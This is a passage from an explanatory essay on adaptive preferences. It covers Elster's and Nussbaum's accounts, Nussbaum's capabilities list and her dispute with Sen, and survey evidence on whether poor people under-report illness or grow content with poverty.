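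Elster counted a preference as adaptive only if the person had wanted the thing before and their wants had changed through a process they neither controlled nor noticed. This leaves out people who change their minds because they have learnt something, deliberately train themselves to want less, or are manipulated by somebody else. Elster thought that changes due to learning usually last, while adaptive preferences can easily reverse, as when a person prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to it. He also proposed a test. If I want to do something and am free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped my desire.

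Nussbaum objects that Elster condemns too many changes in preference. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to be basketball stars, and most of them turn out to be too short. They give up the ambition because they see that it won't happen, much as the fox did with the grapes, and not as part of a plan to improve their characters. They fail Elster's test because they were never free to become stars, but they are probably better off for having given up.

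Elster worried about different cases. Under feudalism people did not aspire to political equality, and the industrial revolution set off a discontent that did a lot of good in the end. A serf who stops wanting equality may have gone through the same mental process as a short man who stops wanting to play professional basketball. For Nussbaum, the difference is that people have a right to political equality but no right to be basketball stars. So we need an account of the central goods people are entitled to in order to tell harmful adjustment from harmless.

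Elster's definition also leaves out some cases that concern Nussbaum and Sen. A woman who has never had clean water, or thought of asking for it, has not given up a desire. The definition excludes manipulation too, though it was central for Mill in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that men want women's affection as well as their obedience, and so have "put everything in practice to enslave their minds", mostly by bringing girls up to believe that their ideal character is submissive. Sen's cases do include wants shaped by a lifetime of habit, and they all involve basic things such as health. Nussbaum thinks he was using an account of central goods without saying so.

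Her argument from institutions applies the same idea to the law. People tend to value an item more when they own it than when they would have to buy it, so laws that assign ownership also affect how much people want things. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that a government cannot justify its laws simply by appealing to preferences those laws helped create. The economist Gary Becker argued that prejudice can work similarly. If teachers and employers believe a group is less productive, its members may invest less in their own education and become less productive as a result.

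Finally, Nussbaum argues from intrinsic worth. Like Sen, she holds that malnutrition and illiteracy matter in themselves, however content people are. Someone who thinks welfare is the fulfilment of desire could accept the arguments from procedure, adaptation and institutions and still reject this one. Nussbaum also gives it the least independent support, though it may be hard to see what more anyone could give.

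### The list

Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks what such a life requires. The version of her list in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003) has ten items, here much shortened:

1. Life: being able to live to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including nourishment and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from assault and domestic violence, and to make choices about sex and reproduction.
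4. Senses, imagination and thought, which require an adequate education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger without fear blighting one's emotional development.
6. Practical reason: being able to form an idea of the good and plan one's life.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with others, and to have their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: being able to live with concern for animals, plants and nature.
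9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, both politically and through property and work.

Nussbaum argues that a government should secure every capability on her list for each citizen, up to some threshold, and that a society is unjust if it neglects one capability to promote the others. She expects each country to work out the details and the list itself to change over time.

Vasanti, Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar all lacked things on this list, while the disappointed basketball player lacks nothing on it. When choosing basic principles, Nussbaum discounts a preference against political liberty or literacy that habit has produced, but she counts a preference for them even if habit produced it. So how a preference came about does not decide whether it is suspect. Adaptation explains why a deprived woman may not ask for something on the list, and why her silence is no evidence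 that it is unimportant, but the list itself needs support from elsewhere.

Nussbaum still draws some of that support from desire. She thinks it matters that people from many cultures would choose the list if they could discuss it without intimidation. Their agreement suggests the list is on the right track and that a political system based on it could last. She also thinks human desires deserve some respect in themselves, because desire is an intelligent part of a person. If, over a long period, most people did not want these capabilities, there might still be arguments for them, but an important political one would be gone.

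Nussbaum emphasizes that people who gain these capabilities do not want to give them up. Women who have learnt to read are glad of it, and those who have learnt to stand up to violent husbands do not want to unlearn it. In Elster's terms, these preferences look like lasting results of learning rather than a taste for city life that fades after a move to the country. Some women do go back to veiling or to life at home. Nussbaum answers that these women are changing what they do and rarely campaign to take the choice away from others. Her example is Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman who regretted giving up the veil but fiercely opposed making it compulsory.

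This is useful evidence, but it may not identify central goods. Few rich people want to give up their comforts either, and that doesn't make a house by the sea a basic entitlement. Nussbaum's witnesses also include many women who had joined groups like SEWA, and women who had left such groups might judge them differently.

People's wishes did change the list. Nussbaum had treated property rights as minor, partly because she associated them with American libertarians who oppose redistribution. Women in India convinced her that owning land in their own names mattered a great deal, so she gave property a prominent place. She added the item on other species because Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on it. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item was a romantic distraction from people's suffering. Nussbaum still believes in the item but is less confident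 in it, because people seem able to get used to life with or without nature.

Nussbaum trusts informed desire less as a guide to what people will grant to others. In "Haimanti", a story by the Indian writer Rabindranath Tagore, a young husband loves and respects his wife and sees that his family's cruelty is destroying her health. He could take her away, but he obeys his father, and she dies. He knows the facts and has thought about them with painful clarity. Nussbaum takes the story to show that some people have no better self beneath their habits, especially when those habits suit them. She expects the results of fair discussion to converge with her list over several generations, but in the short term she would rely on the list.

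Critics of feminism ask what right philosophers have to tell real women what is good for them. Nussbaum replies that governments should aim to secure people's capabilities and let each person decide whether to use them. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but they can support everyone's right to vote. She compares this to religious freedom, which a state can protect without imposing a religion, even one it believes to be true. She adds that noticing people's adaptation to deprivation need not insult them, since Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, used the same idea against British rule when he wrote that Indians had acquired "the mentality of a good country-house servant". Letting each person choose works well for someone who does not want to use a capability herself, but not for someone who thinks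 nobody in her community should have it. Nussbaum accepts that she is overruling that person.

### Nussbaum's disagreement with Sen

Sen gave examples of important capabilities, health and education above all, but never endorsed a list. Nussbaum attributes this reluctance to his respect for democratic debate. She wants everyone above a threshold of capability and leaves open how to divide what remains, while Sen never said how equal people's capabilities should be. As she notes in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Sen proposed capabilities as a basis for comprehensively assessing a nation's quality of life. Her list covers only a core that people of different religions and philosophies could share.

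Nussbaum's main complaint is that Sen's general praise of freedom gives too little guidance. Rich people's freedom to make large political donations reduces the value of everyone else's vote, and a firm's freedom to pollute takes clean air from its neighbours. When she raised this with Sen at a public discussion in 2001, he said that freedom is always good in itself but that people can misuse it, as men can misuse their strength to beat women. Nussbaum disagreed, arguing that a husband's freedom to rape his wife without punishment is unjust by definition and has no good use.

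Nussbaum also compares the right to vote with the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Some motorcyclists would pay more to ride without a helmet than many citizens would pay for their vote, so an economist who went by willingness to pay might conclude that helmets are the more serious issue. Nussbaum thinks the vote is a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet is trivial, and Sen would presumably agree. But she argues that nobody can justify this ranking by appealing to freedom in general, because both are freedoms.

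Nussbaum answers the suggestion that each country should draw up its own list by pointing out that Sen has spent his career refusing to defer to people's existing preferences. If deprived people want too little, they may also ask for too little in a public debate. A nation that doesn't believe in educating girls can still be wrong. Sen could reply that public debate can change what people want, as the government programme did near Mahabubnagar, and that philosophers have blind spots too, as Nussbaum did about property until Indian women told her about it.

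## Do deprived people under-report illness?

Illness is a good test of Sen's claim that deprived people's own reports are bad evidence of how they are doing, because a doctor can examine the same person who answered the survey. Some of Sen's most striking figures are also about illness.

### The widows of Singur

The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted the 1944 survey that Sen often cited, questioning people in Singur, a rural area near Calcutta. Famine had struck Bengal the year before, and the province still recorded about 980,000 deaths in the first half of 1944, some 420,000 more than usual. Nussbaum, citing Sen, reports that 45.6% of the widowers called their health "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent".

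The full results are in Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), but Nussbaum gives neither the number of widows and widowers behind the percentages nor their ages, and both matter. If the widowers were mostly old and many of the widows were young, part of the gap would reflect a real difference in health. Age can hardly explain all of it, though, since it is difficult to believe that no widow felt so-so in the year after a famine. The zero may have more to do with the interview than with how the widows felt. Perhaps the interviewers wrote down "good" for any woman who did not name an illness, or perhaps a widow who depended on her son did not like to complain in front of him. In either case, she might have felt as ill as the widowers did.

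Sen's use of the figures also assumes that the widows were in worse health than the widowers. Several studies have found Indian widows in much worse health than married women, and in a national survey of people aged 45 and over in 2017–18, widows were more likely than widowers to have several illnesses at once. The evidence on death rates is less clear. *Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India* used a survey that followed 82,607 people aged 25 and over between 2004–05 and 2011–12, and found that widowed people who reported an illness died more often than married people. But other researchers using the same survey found that among people aged 25 to 59, widowhood was associated with a slightly smaller increase in the risk of death for women than for men. So the evidence that widows are in worse health than married women is stronger than the evidence that they are in worse health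 than widowers.

Household budgets don't answer the question either. In *Widowhood And Poverty In Rural India*, the economists Jean Dreze and P. V. Srinivasan used spending per head and found no sign that widows were concentrated in poor households. But that measure assumes that everyone in a household gets an equal share, and Sen's work on bargaining within families gives good reason to doubt this.

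Older Indian widows no longer seem to under-report illness. In a 2004 national survey, they reported about 13% more illness than older widowers did. If deprivation alone had led the women of Singur to under-report, it should have had the same effect on these widows.

### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen (2002) later made a similar argument about whole populations in *Health*, a short editorial for the British Medical Journal. He contrasted the "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with the "external" view of doctors and pathologists. Kerala, in south-west India, had the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, at about 74 years for the latter, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, in the east, had low life expectancy, poor schools and poor clinics, but the lowest rate of reported illness. Americans reported even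 higher rates of the same diseases than Keralites did.

Sen attributed this to a lack of schooling as well as medical care, since people who lack both may take treatable conditions to be natural. In an earlier lecture, *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) argued that what we observe depends on where we stand. The moon looks small to anyone on earth, although it is not. A villager in Bihar who has never met a healthy seventy-year-old may likewise be reporting accurately how her health looks from where she is. Sen also accepted that a headache or a dizzy spell is partly a matter of how the patient feels, so it is hard to overrule her about it. His argument works best for conditions that people can have without knowing it, such as high blood pressure.

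Kerala's position at least holds in surveys decades apart. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (T. N. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) used the government's National Sample Surveys and found Kerala at the top both in 1973–74, when its rural rate of new illness was about twice the national average, and in 2014. Bihar was near the bottom both times. People who reported an illness in Bihar and the other poor northern states also tended to report longer ones, as we would expect if they only mentioned serious illnesses. But this second pattern did not hold when Srinivasan and his co-authors adjusted for age, sex and schooling, which made Kerala's illnesses the longest of any state.

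People in Kerala might simply be ill more often, since Kerala has an older population than Bihar. *Understanding levels of morbidity and hospitalization in Kerala, India* (Dilip, 2002) analyses a 1995–96 government survey of 24,401 people in Kerala. In the 15 days before the interview, 67 in every thousand people aged 15 to 39 had been ill, compared with 234 in every thousand aged 60 and over.

Good medical care can also increase the number of sick people by keeping them alive. Suppose, to invent an example, that 10 in every 1,000 people in both states develop heart disease each year. If patients live with it for ten years in Kerala and three in Bihar, about 100 in every 1,000 people in Kerala have heart disease at any time, compared with 30 in Bihar. A survey that recorded every case would still show far more heart disease in Kerala, even if nobody in Bihar misjudged their health.

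Age does not seem to explain the whole difference. Srinivasan and his co-authors adjusted the 2014 survey data for age, sex, schooling, household spending and several other factors, and found that the odds of reporting a recent illness in Bihar were still about a third of those in Kerala. (The odds are the number of people who report an illness for each person who does not.) But their age bands were broad, with everyone between 6 and 61 in one group, and they could not observe how long people survived with each disease. The American figures don't help choose between the explanations, because Americans are older, live longer with chronic disease and see more doctors.

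*Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* found that reported illness also doubled within India between 1995 and 2014, and that reported heart and circulatory disease rose almost sevenfold. Greater awareness may explain some of this, but so may an ageing population and differences between the surveys. Interviewers worked all year in 1995–96 but only from January to June in 2004 and 2014, and illness varies a good deal by season, at least in Kerala.

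### What happens when we compare individuals

If Sen's explanation applies to individuals, Indians with the least schooling should report the least illness. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) found the reverse in three national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. People with no formal education had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the last 15 days, and 1.5 times the odds in the last year, compared with people who had studied beyond secondary school. Those with no formal education also rated their general health as poor more often. Subramanian and his colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reported health.

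Srinivasan and his co-authors got the same result from the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people. The most educated had 41% lower odds of reporting a recent illness than people with no schooling. Among people over 60, the most educated had 57% lower odds of calling their health poor.

Money seems to have the opposite effect. In Dilip's study, the richest quarter of Keralites, measured by household spending per head, had 41% higher odds of reporting an illness than the poorest quarter. Nearly all of the gap was in chronic conditions, which 59 per thousand of the richest reported, against 25 per thousand of the poorest. Rates of short illnesses hardly differed. Hospital stays, which people rarely misreport, were also more common among the richest, at 88 per thousand in a year against 58 among the poorest.

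Dilip doubted that richer people were really less healthy. He suggested that a richer way of life might cause some chronic disease, that better-off people might be more aware of their health, and that poverty might keep people from considering themselves sick. If either of the last two explanations is right, poor Keralites have illnesses that the survey misses. In the 2014 national data, reports of illness also rose with household spending, but the richest fifth were only about two percentage points more likely to report an illness than the poorest fifth. So whether deprived Indians report more or less illness depends on whether deprivation means a lack of schooling or a lack of money.

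The results for schooling are strong evidence against the claim that deprived people report less illness than others, but weaker evidence against the claim that their illness is undercounted, because people can report more illness than others and still leave much of it out. Suppose 60 of every 100 unschooled people are ill and half of them know it, while 25 of every 100 graduates are ill and 20 know it. The unschooled will report 1.5 times as much illness as the graduates but have 2.4 times as much. Subramanian and his co-authors show that reported illness differs between groups in a believable direction, but they do not compare the reports with medical examinations, so they can't show the true size of the gap. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities* (Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which the gap between rich and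 poor tended to be wider in malnutrition and death rates than in self-reported health, a pattern that an undercount of illness among the poor would produce.

### Why states and individuals can show opposite patterns

People in Kerala are better educated than people in Bihar and report more illness, yet better-educated Indians report less illness than less-educated ones. Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows.

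| State | Unschooled people reporting illness | Schooled people reporting illness | Share of people with schooling | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Bihar | 6% | 4% | 50% | 5% |
| Like Kerala | 16% | 10% | 90% | 10.6% |

In both states the unschooled report more illness than their schooled neighbours. But people in the state like Kerala report more than people with the same schooling in the state like Bihar, so its average is about twice as high. If we pooled a thousand people from each state, 7.7% of the unschooled and 7.9% of the schooled would report an illness, and schooling would seem to make almost no difference. Inferring how individuals behave from the averages of the places they live in is a common mistake, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

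Something must therefore raise reports among both schooled and unschooled people in Kerala. It could be real illness or another form of Sen's explanation. He mentioned medical facilities as well as education, and a woman who can't read may still live near a clinic and have neighbours who know what diabetes is. Dilip found a similar contrast within Kerala, where 127 people per thousand reported an illness in the south, which has more hospitals, against 82 in the north. The difference in hospital stays was even larger, which suggests that southerners not only reported more illness but also used hospitals more.

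Reported illness also depends on who answers the survey. In the National Sample Surveys, the head of the household, usually a man, often answers for everyone. In the 2014 survey, the odds of a reported illness were about 1.7 times as high for people who answered for themselves as for people whose answers came from someone else. Dilip noticed that large households reported less illness per person than small ones and thought the informant was probably leaving some out. He recommended using female interviewers and questioning the women directly. If a husband answers for his wife and doesn't notice her illness, or doesn't think it worth mentioning, the survey will count her as healthy however ill she feels.

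### Do people use different standards for "good" health?

Different people can rate the same state of health differently, just as they can the same level of satisfaction. Economists model health as a continuous scale, with cut-points that separate ratings such as "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Deprived people may put their cut-points lower, so that worse health still counts as "good".

Chen and Mahal, in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (2010), looked for such differences among 33,940 Indians aged 60 and over. They compared people with similar chronic diseases, disabilities and recent hospital stays to see whether some groups chose better labels for their health than others. Women's standards differed by region at every level of schooling, in both villages and towns, and so did those of some groups of men. Among people whose health was fair or better, those in the east,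 which includes Bihar, tended to choose a better label than those in the south, which includes Kerala. Within a region, men and women used much the same standards, as did people with and without a completed primary education.

Chen and Mahal thought this lent "limited support" to Sen, which seems about right. Standards differ between Kerala's region and Bihar's, but hardly at all between more and less educated people living in the same place. A person has to see a doctor before she can report a chronic disease, so Chen and Mahal's measure may miss the same illnesses that people themselves miss. But they got similar results when they used only disabilities, which people can notice without a doctor, such as being unable to count the fingers of a hand ten feet away.

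Anchoring vignettes are a more direct way to find people's cut-points. Respondents hear a description of an imaginary person's condition and rate it on the same scale they use for themselves. Everybody rates the same condition, so differences in the ratings should come from differences in standards. In one vignette, a person has chest pains and gets breathless after walking up to 200 metres, but can manage it without help. Of the Indonesians who rated it, 36% called this a severe problem with moving around, almost 35% a moderate problem, almost 19% a mild problem, and about 7% no problem at all.

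To see how the correction works, suppose Cara and Dina each rate their own difficulty moving around from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), then do the same for three imaginary people.

| | Herself | Tired after walking 1 km | Breathless after 200 m | Can't leave the house alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dina | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

By their own ratings, Cara moves around more easily than Dina. But Cara gives herself the same rating as she gives the imaginary person who is breathless after 200 metres, while Dina rates herself between that person and the one who gets tired after a kilometre. Corrected scores run from 1, for someone who rates herself better than all three imaginary people, to 7, for someone who rates herself worse than all three. Cara scores 4 because she ties with the breathless person, and Dina scores 3 because she is just above that person. The corrected scores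 therefore show that Cara has more difficulty moving around than Dina.

Large surveys usually ask only some respondents to rate vignettes. Researchers then estimate how cut-points vary with things like schooling and income, and use those estimates to adjust everyone's answers. Bago d'Uva and her co-authors did this for answers about mobility, memory, pain, self-care, daily activities and distress from about 20,000 adults in Indonesia, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and three Chinese provinces.

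They found that different groups used different standards, but that correcting for this changed the gaps in health between them only a little. The correction widened the gap between rich and poor, as Sen would expect, because the poor had rated the same condition as healthier than the rich did. It slightly narrowed the gap by schooling in Indonesia and India, where the less educated had, if anything, rated the same condition as worse than the more educated did. Sen's critique would predict a larger widening of the gap between rich and poor, and would not predict a narrowing of the gap by schooling.

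Vignettes can't detect every undercount, though. They can show that Cara has a low standard for mobility, but not that she has high blood pressure she doesn't know about, because she will rate herself as well whatever standard she uses. The correction also assumes that people judge others as they judge themselves. That assumption fails for the sort of person Sen and Nussbaum worry about, such as a woman who puts up with her own pain but thinks anyone else in the same state should see a doctor. She will rate the vignette as severe and her own pain as mild, so the correction will make her look healthier than she is.

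### Examining people as well as asking them

The remaining possibility is to examine people and ask them how they are at the same time. Banerjee, Deaton and Duflo did this for *Wealth, Health, and Health Services in Rural Rajasthan* (2004). Between January 2002 and August 2003, their team surveyed 5,759 people in 1,024 households across 100 hamlets in Udaipur, one of India's poorest districts. They measured people's height, weight, blood pressure, lung capacity and haemoglobin, and asked them to place their health on a ten-rung ladder.

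People's measured health was poor. About half of the men and 56% of the women were anaemic (they had too little haemoglobin). The average man had a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 17.8, and 93% of men were below 21, a cut-off for poor nutrition in the United States. Nearly a third or more of adults would have had difficulty walking five kilometres, drawing water from a well or working in the fields without help. Yet 62% of people put their health between the fifth and eighth rungs, and fewer than 7% chose either of the bottom two.

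People in Udaipur knew that they had aches and fevers. When interviewers asked about particular symptoms in the last 30 days, 42% of adults reported headaches, 42% body aches and 33% a fever. But they rated their overall health much better than these symptoms would suggest. Banerjee and his co-authors suggest that the villagers had adapted to being ill and so did not see themselves as particularly unhealthy. This is plausible, but the team interviewed people only once, so it could not observe them adapting. The villagers may also have understood the middle of the ladder to mean "about as healthy as my neighbours", which would have been true for most of them.

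Comparing richer and poorer villagers gives a weaker version of Sen's pattern. The richest third reported an average of 3.96 symptoms, against 3.89 for the poorest third, although fewer of the richest had low haemoglobin. They also rated their overall health higher, at 6.03 against 5.87. These differences are tiny, and even the richest third lived in a very poor district. The study is much stronger evidence that villagers in general rate their poor health generously than that the poorest do so most.

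People had lower lung capacity and lower body mass where the public clinics were worse, even after the team adjusted for age, sex, spending and distance from a road, but they reported no worse symptoms, health or life satisfaction. The team visited each public clinic about once a week and found the smallest ones, which usually had a single nurse, closed 56% of the time during opening hours. A government that judged its clinics by asking people how healthy they felt would have missed the problem. It would not have learnt much by asking patients about their treatment either, since 75% said their last visit to a public clinic had made them feel better. Private "doctors" gave an injection in most visits and 41% of them had no medical degree, yet 81% of their patients said they felt better afterwards.

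A later study, *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018), also found under-reporting when it compared what people said about their health with diagnostic tests on the same people. Self-reports substantially understated how common high blood pressure and lung disease were. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict fairly well who will die. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so better access to testing would uncover more of it without changing how people feel about their lives.

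The people of Udaipur also placed their finances on a ten-rung ladder. The most common answer was the bottom rung, and more than 70% of people lived in households that put themselves on the bottom three. This makes it unlikely that villagers avoided low numbers or made everything sound better than it was to the interviewers. They may have known how much more money other people had but known few people in much better health.

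## Do poor people become satisfied with poverty?

Villagers in Udaipur rated their health generously but placed their finances at the bottom of the ladder, so they evidently knew they were poor. They could still have been satisfied with their lives. Sen wrote in 1990 that people in long-standing deprivation "make great efforts to take pleasure in small mercies".

A doctor can check whether a woman who calls herself healthy is anaemic, but nobody can measure how satisfied she ought to be, so researchers have to test Sen's idea less directly. If he is right, people's satisfaction should fall when they enter lasting poverty, then recover as they stop expecting more. People who have been poor for a long time should also report more satisfaction than we would expect from their conditions. The second prediction is harder to test because it is unclear how much satisfaction to expect. If the poor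 rate their satisfaction at 5 and the rich at 7, a critic can always say that the gap should have been 4 points. But if the poor are clearly dissatisfied, it is hard to argue that poverty makes people content.

### Falling into poverty

In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014) tested whether people's life satisfaction recovers after they become poor. They used yearly interviews from the German Socio-Economic Panel, in which almost 54,000 adults gave about 440,000 ratings of their life satisfaction, from 0 to 10, between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median, the European Union's usual definition.

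They compared each person's answers while poor with the same person's answers at other times, so it didn't matter if some people were always cheerful or always gave high numbers. They estimated a drop of 0.138 points for being poor at all, plus 0.429 times the fraction by which a person's income fell short of the poverty line. Someone living on half the poverty-line income would therefore lose about 0.35 points (0.138 + 0.5 × 0.429), which is about as much as people lose when they separate from a spouse.

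To see whether the drop in satisfaction faded, Clark and his colleagues took 8,115 cases in which they could observe someone becoming poor, and grouped the answers by how long the person had been poor. Satisfaction fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points in the first year and stayed that much lower, even for people who had been poor for five years or more. Women recovered somewhat after five years, but fewer than 300 of their roughly 4,600 spells of poverty lasted that long. The recovery came from women who were 60 or over when they became poor, some of whom may have been getting over a husband's death.

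Adaptation might have been hidden if people became poorer over time, but accounting for the depth of poverty made no difference. It might also have been hidden if resilient people both adapted and escaped poverty quickly, leaving the less resilient behind. When the researchers excluded everyone who was poor only briefly, satisfaction still stayed flat as time in poverty increased.

Rafael Di Tella and his colleagues had reached a different result for income in general. Using the same German panel, they found that people adapted completely to changes in income within four years. But their study covered all changes, up and down, and few were falls into poverty, so it doesn't show that people adapt to poverty. Clark and his co-authors also looked at people whose income fell without making them poor, and found that their satisfaction stayed down for as long as their income did, which is hard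 to reconcile with Di Tella's result. Becoming poor lowered satisfaction about twice as much as these other losses did.

The study is good evidence that Germans who become poor do not get used to it within a few years, but Sen was mostly writing about people who had never known anything better. The study left out anyone who was already poor when first interviewed, because there was no way to tell how long they had been poor. It also compared each person's poor years with their better years, which can't be done for people who have been poor all their lives. The closest it came to studying them was to group people by their fathers' education, a rough guide to social class, and the results were much the same in each group.

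### Moving out of a shack

Some of the best evidence that poor people adapt to their circumstances comes from people whose lives improved. TECHO, a Latin American charity, builds small houses for families in slums, who typically live in shacks of cardboard, tin and plastic with dirt floors. Each house has 18 square metres of space, a raised floor to keep out damp, and a proper roof, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that.

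TECHO, a charity that builds houses, can't afford to help every family, so it draws lots. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) used the lottery as an experiment with 2,373 households in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay in *The Half-Life of Happiness*. TECHO built in some settlements earlier than in others, so when the interviewers returned, the earlier houses were on average 24 months old and the later ones 16.

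| Satisfied or very satisfied with | Families not offered a house | Extra among families offered one, 16 months | Extra among families offered one, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Floor | 37% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Walls | 30% | 29 points | 13 points |
| Roof | 32% | 29 points | 17 points |

By 24 months, 60% of the gain in satisfaction with life had disappeared. Satisfaction with the floor fell least, by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Interviewers inspected the buildings and found little deterioration, except perhaps in the walls.

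The lottery decided who got a house but not which settlements came first, so the comparison between 16 and 24 months isn't a true experiment. It is more credible because the two sets of settlements were equally satisfied beforehand. Missing answers are a more awkward problem. Many of the families in El Salvador who weren't offered a house did not answer the question about quality of life, and the researchers filled in 84 missing answers as "satisfied". Without those 84 answers, the gain is about 26 points at 16 months and 10 at 24 months, so a similar share of it disappears.

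These families had got used to having a decent house, but that doesn't show that they had ever got used to a shack, or that poor people learn to be content. Before the lottery, only about 27% were satisfied with their quality of life, and only about one in six with their walls or roof.

Satisfaction also rose among families who weren't offered a house, from about 27% to 53%, and the filled-in answers account for only about five points of that. Something else must have changed in their lives or in how they answered. Without a comparison group of families who lost the lottery, the charity might have credited its houses with that rise too.

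The fading is still a problem for a utility metric. An official who surveyed the families at two years would think the houses had helped much less than one who surveyed them at 16 months, though the roofs still kept out the rain. The same might happen to Bina's score after her food parcel. And if people generally get used to gains but not to lasting losses, an official who went by satisfaction would put more money into keeping people out of poverty than into helping those already in it. That is speculative, because the German and Latin American researchers studied very different people and asked different questions.

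### What a scale shift could hide

People's answers may also change because they now mean something different by the numbers. Suppose a woman rates her life against the best life she can imagine for someone like her. If *h* is how satisfied she really feels, and *c* is how satisfied she would feel in that best life, she answers 10 × *h*/*c*.

| | How she feels | Best life she can imagine | Her answer |
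|---|---|---|---|
| Before becoming poor | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| First year of poverty | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Fifth year, feelings have adapted | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Fifth year, scale has shifted | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Fifth year, scale has shifted and she feels worse | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

Her answer is 8 in the fifth year whether her feelings have adapted or her scale has shifted. But German answers didn't recover, so Clark and his co-authors conclude that there is nothing for adaptation or scale shift to explain. That is nearly right, but they don't rule out the case in the last row of the table, in which people feel worse and worse but lower their standards at the same rate. A satisfaction survey would then miss some of the harm of poverty. Poor people could also come to imagine better lives than before and give lower numbers to the same feelings. This seems less likely, though people who spend time among richer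 neighbours might do it.

The TECHO families quite plausibly came to judge their satisfaction by higher standards. A family that has moved into a dry house may start thinking about a kitchen. If so, part of the apparent fading in satisfaction is a change in how they use words like "satisfied", and they may be nearly as pleased with the house as they were at first.

Prati and Senik's method of comparing memories with earlier answers could help here. Suppose a mother says she is "satisfied" at 16 months, but at 24 months remembers having been only "regular", the next answer down. She has probably become harder to please, unless she is instead remembering how bare the house was when her family moved in.

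### Lower standards without satisfaction

The evidence that poor people have lower standards is stronger than the evidence that they are content. Barr and Clark (2010), in *Do the Poor Adapt to Low Income, Minimal Education and Ill-health?*, studied what people in a developing country thought was necessary to "get by" and to "live well". (This is David Clark, not the Andrew Clark who worked on the German data.) People thought more income was necessary if they or their neighbours had higher incomes, and better-educated people thought more education was necessary.

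Sen would expect poorer people to set lower standards for the income they need, though the link may also arise because people with high standards work harder to earn more. But a low standard can still be out of reach. Suppose one woman earns $100 a month and thinks she needs $150, while another earns $1,000 and thinks she needs $700. The poorer woman's standard is much lower, but only she earns less than she thinks she needs. Barr and Clark (2007) described these answers as aspirations in an earlier version of the work, *A Multidimensional Analysis of Adaptation in a Developing Country Context*. That may go too far, since someone can think $150 is enough to get by and still hope for $500.

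Health didn't fit the pattern. People thought they needed better health to get by when more of those around them were ill or disabled. Sen's example of a villager in Bihar, who expects little because she has never met a healthy seventy-year-old, would lead us to expect the opposite. Perhaps people learn how much harm illness does by living with those who are sick.

People also differ in what they mean by "poor." Clark and Qizilbash found that some South Africans set standards so strict that a person might have to be in a terrible state to count as poor, but that many people still met those standards.

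Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001) interviewed 83 people in the slums of Calcutta for *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, a small but much-cited study of extreme poverty. The blog post *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012) quotes their scores from the book *Authentic Happiness*, on a scale from 1 to 3. The slum dwellers averaged 1.93 for life satisfaction, which is slightly dissatisfied, while students at Calcutta University averaged 2.43. But the slum dwellers were satisfied with particular parts of their lives, giving 2.56 to their morality, 2.55 to their food, 2.50 to their families and 2.40 to their friends. Income got the lowest of these scores, 2.12, which is still on the satisfied side.

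The 83 people rated every part of their lives above 2 but their lives as a whole below it, which is odd. They may have been thinking about something the specific questions didn't cover, or a general question may lead people to compare themselves with others. Either way, one can cite them as content or discontented, depending on the question. If they were eating badly, the 2.55 for food is the score most likely to understate their deprivation, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they were.

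In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, Biswas-Diener attributed much of the satisfaction he found among poor people to relationships. Even sex workers with bad childhoods and dismal working conditions often took comfort in their children and friends. He also thought the results did not support romantic ideas about the "noble poor". Other researchers later used the same approach in Nicaragua, with groups including sex workers and people living on a city dump, and again found slightly negative overall satisfaction among the marginalised urban groups.

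### Poor countries and rich countries

People in poor countries generally rate their lives much lower than people in rich ones. In the 2022 World Happiness Report, which uses Gallup polls, no country with output per head under $4,500 averaged above 5.5 out of 10. Only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7.

Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder whose top rung is "the best possible life for you". Someone who had adapted to poverty could honestly place herself near the top, because the best life possible for her might not be much better than the one she has. People in poor countries don't do this, which suggests that many of them have a wider idea of what is possible.

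But the gap between rich and poor countries depends on the question. The World Values Survey asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Gallup's survey. In the latest round of the World Values Survey, average satisfaction had no significant relationship to a country's income. The survey covers only 40% of Gallup's countries, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in results. In countries covered by both, answers to the satisfaction question averaged a full point higher than answers to Gallup's question, and earlier comparisons found that the difference was larger in poor countries.

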